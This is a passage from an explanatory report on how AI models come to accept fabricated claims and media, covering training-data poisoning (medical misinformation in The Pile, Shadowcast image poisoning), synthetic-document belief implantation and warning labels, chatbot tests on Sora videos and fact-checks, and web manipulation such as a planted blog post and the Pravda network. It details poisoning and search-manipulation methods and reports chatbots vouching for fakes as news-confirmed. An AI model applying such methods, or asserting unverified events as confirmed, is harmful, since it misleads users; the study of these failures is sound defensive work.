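Another poisoning study used false claims instead of a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, even a small amount of misinformation in the training data could produce a harmful model.

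Much of the medical material in The Pile is of good quality. According to the supplement by Alber and colleagues, most of its mentions of medical concepts come from papers and abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. These good sources evidently did not cancel out the misinformation, which is a worse result than competition between true and false reports would suggest. The amount of competition varies a lot within medicine, however. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequently mentioned subjects, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest, so there would be few true claims to counter a false one about a rarely mentioned drug.

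The damage can be hard to notice. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) cites a poisoning study in which the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A benchmark covers only a sample of medical knowledge and may include no questions on the poisoned subject. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) similarly argues that scores on standard tasks do not reveal when a model loses facts during training. A developer therefore has to test a model with questions about the Alder Bridge to find out whether it has absorbed that story.

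Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This method suits medicine better than news, because a database of drugs can be fairly complete, but few databases record that a particular bridge did not collapse on a particular day.

An increase in harmful answers is more relevant to belief than gibberish is, but it does not show that a model holds a false claim consistently or would defend it. The study examines deliberate attacks, though accidental errors could have the same effect. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, told NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that relying on unverified training data leaves language models vulnerable to inaccurate information in general.

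### Poisoned pictures

In *Shadowcast*, an early attack on vision-language models, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) added image-text pairs to the finetuning data of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters. The text matched what a person would see in each picture, but the researchers had imperceptibly altered the picture so that the model's vision encoder represented it much like a picture of something else.

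The models then misread new, unaltered pictures. Some identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden, or confused a car's engine warning light with its low-fuel light. Others described junk food as nutritious or video games as good for children's physical health, in prose that human judges found coherent. The attack worked with as few as 50 poisoned examples. It also worked after the images were compressed, and when Xu and colleagues prepared them using a different model from the one they attacked.

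The clean data contained only 3,500 pairs, so the fifty poisoned pairs made up about 1.4% of the total, thousands of times the share in the largest pretraining test by Souly and colleagues. We can infer little from this result about how many poisoned pictures would matter among the billions in a pretraining set.

The attack also made models misread images rather than changing what they knew about events. A model that has absorbed a hoax may describe a photograph accurately and still be wrong about what happened. An ordinary fabricated photograph needs no hidden changes, because its visible content is already false. *Shadowcast* is more relevant to how developers check their data, because a reviewer could look at every one of its image-text pairs, find that picture and text agree, and approve them all.

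### Warnings on the documents

If developers can't remove every fabrication, they might label the ones they recognise. Slocum and colleagues tested a strong form of labelling by starting every invented document with a warning that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also used the warning to summarise the invented story and list its false parts.

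Both warnings weakened models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. More conspicuous wording didn't help either. Models still came to believe the plausible claims when trained on documents labeled as fakes from "Makebelievistan".

The models could understand the warnings. When shown a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, they easily found the warning and recognised the document as false. During training, they either did not use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

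This is less surprising given how training works. A document about the Alder Bridge that opens with a warning still describes broken arches and a collapse on 3 May, and a model that has stored these details will predict the text better. The model could store them as details of a fake story, but the loss is just as low if it stores them as facts, as long as no other document in the training data contradicts them.

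An instruction to pretend did prevent belief when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation began with a prompt that gave the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. After training, with the prompt removed, the model did not believe the claims. A similar instruction above ordinary documents prevented belief in the egregious claims and weakened but did not eliminate belief in the others on the hardest test.

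Slocum and colleagues suspect that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. Another possible reason is that the model could copy the false facts from the prompt without storing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the story and did little. The conversational format alone wasn't enough either, because a plain warning in invented conversations again reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

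These tests do not show that fact-checks backfire. A labelled document has one warning at the top, followed by a long text that treats the falsehood as true. A newspaper fact-checking the claim would repeatedly state that the bridge is standing, quote the highway authority and perhaps show a new photograph, which would give the model true statements to learn. The results come from one team, mostly from one model, and from finetuning on a single claim at a time. Warnings might work better in pretraining, where the same kind of label could appear on thousands of unrelated falsehoods.

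### Do models recognise the documents as synthetic?

Invented documents may look artificial even without a warning. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-written a sample of 40 training documents looked. For most claims, it rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning. Finetuning on these documents still changed the model's beliefs.

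The finetuned models rated the documents about their own claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, including one about a vote on abortion in Kansas, they even rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's rating of a document's authenticity can therefore depend on whether it already believes the contents. This is a problem for developers who want to use a model to filter out fabrications, because a model that already believes the Alder Bridge story may rate further reports of the collapse as especially convincing.

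Giving models information about the technique didn't reduce their belief in the false claims either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the article by Wang and colleagues that describes the technique, then implanted the claims. In a separate test, they put the article in the prompt of models they had already implanted with the claims.

### How a model could learn to trust a source

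A warning does little if ignoring it doesn't make the model's predictions worse during training. A source label could work better if the model has already learned whether statements with that label help it predict other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a small artificial world.

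The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions, which stated who an alias stood for, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as a reliable tag and an unreliable tag. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. For example, if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might say that "abc" was Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

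In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions. This time, the definitions were correct whichever tag they had. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do that in the first stage.

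The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different random aliases and tags. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in larger models. It also appeared in several other language model families.

One possible explanation is that each training example pushes the model's weights in a certain direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that this direction was closer to the one produced by the matching questions and answers when a definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition therefore also moved the model some way toward the right answers. They consider this at most a partial explanation and say they don't have a conclusive one.

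They also checked whether the model looks up the source when it answers. A simple classifier of the kind used in truth probes could not predict from the model's activations which tag an alias had come with. This suggests that the tag affects how much the model learns during training, but that the model may not keep the link between claim and source afterwards. If a trusted newspaper printed the Alder Bridge story and later retracted it, a model that learned this way could not simply discount what it had learned from that report.

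A model can also absorb mistakes from a source it has learned to treat as reliable. In a variation of the experiment, the reliable tag marked correct definitions only 95% of the time, and the unreliable tag marked wrong ones only 95% of the time. The model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers, so it absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones. A fabricated photograph might therefore mislead a model more on the website of a respected newspaper than on an obscure blog, even if the blog also published a correction.

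One result fits the idea of trust less well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model to name the person behind an alias, it did better on aliases with a completely new tag than on aliases with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two training stages.

Slocum and colleagues found little evidence of a similar effect in their more realistic documents. Rewriting the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered much more.

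The two studies may be compatible. In the artificial world, sources conflicted and the tags separated true definitions from false ones almost perfectly, whereas all the documents in the finetuning experiment agreed. A source's reputation may matter more when a respected newspaper reports that the bridge is standing and an unknown website reports that it fell, but neither experiment tested such a conflict between realistic documents.

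### Source names and repetition

A source label can also help a model learn more from good text when most of its training data is poor. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, measured how much knowledge a model can store per parameter when seven eighths of its training data is junk. When the junk looked like random facts, the model stored much less useful knowledge unless it was trained for far longer.

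Adding a special token to the start of the useful text recovered part of the loss. With this label, a model trained on junk and 300 repetitions of each useful fact stored as much as a model trained on 100 repetitions without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a website's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every text from that site. Developers would not need to identify the good sites, because the model would learn during training which ones are rich in knowledge and store more from them.

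This suggestion is practical, but "rich in knowledge" here means only that a source's subjects come up often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues contrast this with their own experiment, where documents are useful because they agree with other data. If a website invents a bridge collapse and publishes 300 articles about it, those false claims also come up often, so a model trained with domain names might learn that the site's text is worth storing.

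Agreement with other data is a better guide to truth than frequency, but websites that copy a false story from each other also agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could provide support that only seems consistent. Judging a source by agreement works best when the source also covers many subjects on which the rest of the training data is right, since its errors on those subjects would count against it.

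### Labels on images

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried their experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, using a small image-recognition network. Each picture showed a grid of digits, which served as an alias. In the definitions, the network learned the letters assigned to all the digits in a grid at once, and in the questions it had to give the letter for one highlighted digit. A pattern of pixels at the top of each definition replaced the tag, with one pattern for definitions that matched the questions and another for those that did not.

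The network again learned more from definitions with the reliable pattern. This shows that the effect requires neither language nor a language model's architecture. In principle, a vision-language model could therefore learn to use a visible mark, such as a news agency's logo or an image generator's watermark, to predict how well a picture's content fits the rest of its training data.

News photographs are very different from handwritten digits. The network learned arbitrary letters, and the pattern was always in the same place and always correct. Real marks are easy to crop out or forge. A logo also identifies at most who published a picture, and a genuine agency photograph can carry a false caption. A label in the accompanying text, such as the outlet's name, would be easier for developers to add. But a captioning model could drop the label when it rewrites the text, and the model being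 trained would then learn about the ruined bridge without the one clue to where the picture came from.

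## Does a model accept a fabricated image or video that a user shows it?

A user might upload the photograph of the ruined Alder Bridge and ask whether it is real. The picture enters the model's context without changing its weights, and the answer depends on how much the model relies on the picture compared with what it learned in training and what it can look up. In tests from 2025 and 2026, chatbots often called fabricated pictures and videos genuine, and sometimes added that news reports had confirmed the event. They also called some real footage fake, so making them more suspicious would not be enough.

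### Videos made with Sora

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos, each based on a claim NewsGuard had already found false. Sora marks its videos with a moving logo, which the analysts removed with a free online tool. They uploaded the videos with and without the logo to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each, which made 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

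| Chatbot | Failure rate without the logo | Failure rate with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

A chatbot failed if it didn't say that the video was AI-generated, even if it declined to answer. Grok's 95% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often it claimed that the event took place. Of the answers "I can't tell", "this is not AI-generated" and "this happened", only the last affirms the event, and Chomnalez and Marchl don't give separate totals for the three.

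Their examples do include some clear affirmations. One video appeared to show a US immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini placed the incident at the border with Mexico and said that news sources confirmed it or were consistent with it. All three chatbots vouched for a video of an airline employee kicking a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. ChatGPT said only that a video on digital IDs in British phones did not appear to be AI-generated.

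When the Sora logo was visible, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence that the video was AI-generated, and they also seemed to search more thoroughly for fact-checks. But Grok read the logo on one video, about Pakistan giving fighter jets to Iran, without recognizing it as a sign of AI generation, and attributed the video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

Twenty videos is a small sample, and two questions about the same video are not independent tests, so Gemini's lead could partly be luck. The models are also no longer current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* identifies them as presumably Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers included this disclosure in only 2.5% of the tests.

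### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a longer trial using claims that were already circulating. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their article on it, and again afterwards. In five months, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these figures don't give an error rate.

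In 14 of the 33 earlier cases, at least one model called a generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video real. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. In another 12 cases, a model misidentified what a picture or video showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton, and ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Software that detects AI-generated images would not have caught these two errors, because both scenes were filmed with a camera.

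Publishing the fact-checks often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok cited Full Fact when it stopped calling a generated image of burning ambulances real. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

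The corrected answers often cited the new articles, so the models had probably found a reliable report rather than become better at judging pictures. A similar change happened before the US elections of November 2026. According to Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated an unfounded allegation from a video clip probably altered with AI. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, the tools cited the fact-checkers instead. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available at first, as is usual when a fabrication about breaking news appears.

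The companies objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that the reporters used its developer API instead of ChatGPT, and that their prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. The use of links matters because a model that could not open them would have answered without seeing the images. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

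### Their own makers' pictures, and real ones

*When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published by NDTV, describes two cases in which a chatbot failed to recognise a picture made with its own company's image generator. In one, Google's AI search mode authenticated a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. A web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. In the other, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot accepted as real a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that someone had made with Gemini.

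A chat model's weights don't contain a list of the images that other users have generated, so the model has to judge a picture from its appearance unless its developer connects it to a separate detector. Google has done this for Gemini. In five of NewsGuard's tests, Gemini recognised every picture from Google's generator, even after the analysts had removed the visible marks.

Chatbots can also reject real footage. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok called an authentic video of the shooting a "meme edit" and wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". International Business Times' *False AI 'Fact-checks' Stir Online Chaos After Kirk Assassination* quotes Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose team analysed several videos of the shooting and found no evidence of tampering. Grok's training data presumably ended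 before the shooting, so everything it had learned about Kirk would have implied that he was alive.

The same article describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. NewsGuard's test contained no real videos, so a chatbot that called every surprising video fake would have scored perfectly, but it would have misled everyone who asked about Kirk.

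Academic tests therefore include both real and generated videos. *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models on 400 highly deceptive generated videos and 100 real ones, which experts had annotated for 15 kinds of visual, physical and temporal cues. The models were much better at some cues than others, and smaller open models sometimes beat stronger commercial ones on a particular cue. A model that always answered "generated" would still be right 80% of the time, so an overall score would mean little without separate results for the real videos.

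*Artifact-Bench* (2026) also has models compare the realism of two videos and identify specific flaws, and it includes animation as well as realistic footage. In October, *Verus-Insight* (2026) still described general-purpose models as having limited ability to find subtle flaws and pinpoint where and when they occur. It adds that a correct verdict doesn't show that the model's reasons are correct. In NewsGuard's test, chatbots that had spotted the Sora logo often also mentioned distortions and unnatural lighting. They may have noticed these independently, or listed typical flaws of generated video after reading the logo.

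### When a picture conflicts with stored knowledge

If a model has learned that the Alder Bridge is standing, a photograph of the bridge in ruins conflicts with what it learned. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied how two open models, LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3, resolve such conflicts. They showed the models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, along with the start of a sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the".

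Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 gave it practically 100%. With the picture, the probabilities fell to 17% and 0.02%, and "sun" became the more likely word in both models. Across more than 430 examples per model, the word that fitted common knowledge was more likely than the word that fitted the picture in only 27% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3 (the paper also gives 18% for Gemma 3).

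Ortu and colleagues looked for where this happens by measuring which word each part of the network favoured. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the input, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The attention heads tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while the MLP blocks tended to favour the word that matched stored knowledge. A small number of heads settled the conflict, mostly in the last layers.

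The researchers picked the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group directed about 61% of its attention to the image and the second about 29%. They then changed these attention weights as the model produced its next word:

picture-favouring heads: attention to image × (1 − λ)

knowledge-favouring heads: attention to text × (1 + λ)

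Setting λ to 0.5, for example, halves the first group's attention to the image and multiplies the second group's attention to the text by 1.5. At the best settings, the share of answers that fitted common knowledge rose to 74% for LLaVA-NeXT and 83% for Gemma 3. Negative values of λ, which strengthen the image's influence, lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. Changing 100 random heads had little effect, so the selected heads seem to help determine the outcome.

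When the researchers suppressed the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image, the models were still just as good at saying whether an object was present. The heads focused on the part of the picture that caused the conflict. Blanking out the 10 to 30% of the image that they attended to most caused a sharp increase in the share of answers based on common knowledge, while blanking out random parts hardly changed it.

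The sentence referred to the picture, so "sun" was a reasonable way to finish it and doesn't mean that LLaVA-NeXT came to believe wolves howl at the sun. The two models are also small and old by current standards, and the experiment tested a single word rather than a considered answer about whether a picture is authentic. But the result does suggest why a question such as "What happened to this bridge?" is risky, since answering it means describing the picture, and the picture shows rubble.

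### Real pictures that support a false conclusion

A set of pictures can mislead a model even if none of them is fabricated. *VisualMontage* took images from videos of real events and some films, gave them accurate captions, and arranged them as social media posts that together suggested something false. For example, photographs of residents waiting and then of a rescue boat leaving, without the pictures of the evacuation in between, could suggest that the rescuers had abandoned the residents.

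Researchers tested 544 false claims on 12 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, and counted how often each model accepted them. NewsGuard's test does not include this figure.

| What the model received | Six commercial models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.45% | 1.89% |
| Images from the whole video, in order | 7.61% | 9.01% |
| Images from the whole video, shuffled | 7.92% | 8.46% |
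| A misleading selection and order | 61.93% | 68.71% |

The models were misled by a selection of images that left out crucial moments and an order that made the remaining ones look connected. Simple confusion about the order of events does not explain the result, because shuffling images from the whole video made almost no difference. More capable models were also misled. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 1.1% of the claims when it saw images from the whole video in order, but about 64% when it saw the misleading selection. When the models accepted a false claim, they reported an average confidence of more than 80%.

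Having another model review the posts helped somewhat, but false claims still succeeded in 35 to 77% of cases, depending on the set-up. These posts were designed to mislead, so we can't infer from these rates how often an ordinary social media feed would mislead a model. The models also judged the claims from the posts they received, whereas a chatbot with web access might find a full account of the event. But if no such account exists, real photographs of a closed bridge, an ambulance and a crane lifting stone might convince a model that the Alder Bridge had fallen.

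### Whether a model can tell what it saw

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what a model says it sees is actually in the picture. It used the psychological idea of reality monitoring, which is the ability to distinguish things one has perceived from things one has imagined. The researchers put a concept such as "pizza" directly into a model's activations and asked the model what it could see, whether anyone had inserted a thought and what the thought was.

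They first found a direction v in the model's activations that represents the concept, much as a truth probe finds a direction for "true". They then added it to the activations h:

h → h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of h, so α = 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as h.

Only one of six models, Gemma-3-27B, could reliably identify inserted concepts. When shown a blank grey image, it named the concept as an inserted thought in 35% of trials, and it almost never reported an inserted thought when there was none. But in another 23% of trials, it listed the concept as something it could see, and doubling the strength of the insertion raised that share to 51%. When the image showed an unrelated object, the share of correct reports fell from 35% to about 3%.

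The results were worse when the researchers inserted the concept at the positions where the language model processes the picture. Gemma-3-27B then reported seeing the absent object in almost half of the trials and hardly ever reported an inserted thought.

The same thing happened when the prompt asked for an ordinary caption and didn't mention thoughts. For 108 real photographs, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues inserted the concept of an object that was not in the picture. In the strongest case, 87% of the captions mentioned this object, compared with none without the insertion. When they asked whether the object was in the picture, the share of wrong "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12 and 19%, and inserting an unrelated concept had a similar effect. A direct question about one detail may therefore be safer than a request for a description.

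This experiment shows that a model's claim to see a detail in a picture is not reliable evidence that the detail came from the picture. It doesn't show how often models make such mistakes on their own, because it inserted a concept into the model's activations, which doesn't happen when a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot. A false caption or a leading question might also activate the idea of a collapse and add details to the model's description, but the experiment did not test that.

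### What watermarks and provenance records can establish

A better way to identify generated media is to look for signals that the generator put in the file. One is a provenance record in the C2PA format, also known as Content Credentials. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, this record is signed and shows who issued it and how AI was involved. The other is an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which slightly changes the pixels or sound in a way that special software can detect.

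OpenAI puts both a record and a watermark in the images that its tools generate, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. The record contains more information than the watermark, but editing, converting or sharing the file can remove it. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. A reporter at The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its record when he used the download button but lost it when he right-clicked and chose "Save as".

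A chatbot may not be able to read these signals. When the reporter gave ChatGPT a video that still had its record, ChatGPT confidently denied that the record existed, probably because it received the video's frames without the attached information. A separate checking tool is therefore a better choice, and such tools have become easier to find. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026. The detector checks images, video and audio from Google and from partners that use the same watermark. Google says that more than 180 billion items carry the watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). OpenAI's own checker looks only for signals from OpenAI's tools.

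If a checker finds no mark in a file, that is some evidence that the file is real, but far from proof. The file may come from a camera, but it may also come from a generator that adds no marks or one that the checker doesn't cover, or someone may have removed the mark. Suppose that a picture is equally likely to be generated or real, that 70% of generated pictures still have a readable mark when they reach a user, and that no real ones do. If the checker finds nothing, the probability that the picture is generated falls from 50% to about 23%.

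Now suppose the picture might be a deliberate hoax, and that 95% of hoaxers remove the mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one. Finding no mark then lowers the odds that the picture is fake only to 0.95:1, or a probability of about 49%. The check gives the user almost no information, because the people most determined to deceive are also the most likely to avoid leaving a mark.

Finding a mark is much more informative, but it only shows that a certain company's tool made or processed the file. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds SynthID and C2PA Signals* reports OpenAI's caution that its checker does not verify whether an image is accurate or in the right context. If someone used an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph of a fallen bridge, the result could carry a mark even though the bridge did fall. Conversely, the pictures in VisualMontage could all have flawless camera records and still support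 a false conclusion.

An AI-generated label discloses how a video was made, but the post can still contain a false claim about what happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in the Chinese city of Chongqing that never happened. The authorities detained the person who published it, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated.

Fact-checkers therefore combine these signals with other evidence. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rejected a video that appeared to show Prince Harry hitting his wife. A detection tool had found that someone "made or edited" it with OpenAI's technology, and no established news outlet had reported such an incident. The lack of reports is strong evidence here because newspapers around the world would have covered it. It would be much weaker evidence about the Alder Bridge on the morning of 3 May, when a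 real collapse might not have reached the news yet.

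## Do chatbots repeat fabrications they find on the web?

Chatbots can repeat fabrications that no one uploaded to them, because many search the web before they reply. In February 2026, one invented blog post changed the answers of ChatGPT and two Google products within a day. Chatbots are most likely to repeat a fabrication when few other pages cover the subject. How often they repeat false claims in general is less clear. Two teams that tested claims from the same Russian network in 2025 found rates of 33% and 5%.

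### How a page gets into an answer

When web search is on, Copilot turns the user's message into a short query for the Bing search engine, according to Microsoft. The search engine compares the query with its index, a stored record of pages it has visited, and ranks the pages that match. It generally favours pages whose words fit the query and whose sites have a good reputation, for instance from many other sites linking to them. Software then selects passages, and sometimes images, from the top few pages and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its answer from the question, the selected material and what it learned in training.

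Each step between a user's question and the model's answer can favor a false claim. Suppose a user asks "Why did the Alder Bridge collapse?" and the model searches for "Alder Bridge collapse cause". The best matches are pages that describe a collapse. A council page about next week's resurfacing work would be good evidence that the bridge is standing, but it ranks low because it doesn't mention a collapse. The passage selected from a page may leave out a later line that marks the story as a joke. Finally, the model may state the claim as fact without mentioning that it comes from a single page.

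As in training data, a hoax about the Golden Gate Bridge would appear among many true pages on the web, but the only pages about the Alder Bridge may be the hoax and its copies. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a "data void". A search engine still returns its best matches for such a subject, even if all of them are false.

### One blog post about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how little it takes to get chatbots to repeat a fabrication. He posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets few visitors, and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist.

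Germain recalls in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours. Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was better at spotting the fabrication or just slower to pick up the page.

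Hardly anyone had searched for the subject, so Germain's page had almost no competition. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then, because it had been mentioned in several blog posts and in his BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen its position in search results. But this is only his guess, and his page and Notopoulos's article may have differed in other ways.

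When Gizmodo later asked the same question, AI Overviews answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters. When pressed, it dismissed Germain's victory as fake and linked to his post. Full Fact saw similar improvements after publishing its fact-checks. In both cases, the systems may simply have found the correction.

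Germain had also written a made-up story about traffic police officers who excelled at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during their conversation, after the BBC article had come out. Google's AI Overviews described a fictional officer, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directs traffic with hoops. Google had stopped repeating the hot-dog story by then, but it still repeated this very similar one.

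Some of the other examples Germain found could do harm. A maker of cannabis gummies got AI tools to describe its products as "free from side effects", and AI tools answered questions about hair transplants in Turkey with material from companies' press releases.

### What Google changed

Google updated its spam policies on 15 May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The old definition of spam covered attempts to deceive users or push content up the search rankings. The new definition, which Schwartz quotes in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results.

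*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links the update to the BBC's investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the purpose was to make clear that the policies cover all of Search. If Google was already enforcing these rules in February, they didn't stop Germain's page.

The policies are also about manipulation, and a page can be false without being manipulative in this sense. Germain wrote his article to fool AI tools, so it seems to break the rule. But someone who invents a collapse at the Alder Bridge to frighten the neighbours may not have thought about search engines. The policies apply more clearly to large operations, since Google lists mass-produced pages, automatic translations and republished articles as forms of abuse.

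### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is an operation of roughly this kind. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as about 150 sites that collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

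The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected in February 2025 that the real audience for some Russian online propaganda was chatbots. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this tactic "LLM grooming" but describes the intent only as "potential".

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. They identified the stories as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in the remaining 18.2%, according to The Decoder.

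Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found far less repetition in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

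Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Another three were about broad claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, one of them about 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 (0%) |
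| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because some subjects have no better sources, and they find little evidence of successful grooming. The comparison includes only three broad questions, so it is less solid than 416 answers might suggest, but it fits what happened with the hot dogs.

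The chatbots also differed widely from one another. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site and Grok did so six times, so the other 28 citations must have come from Copilot, in more than a quarter of its 104 answers. Most of the citations came with a caution or a link to known disinformation campaigns, but about a third of those that didn't support the claim presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which a reader could easily take to mean that the matter was unsettled.

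Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the other 17 must have had some other basis. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and cited no Pravda sites. Its false answers may have come from other web pages, from something it learned in training, or from guessing.

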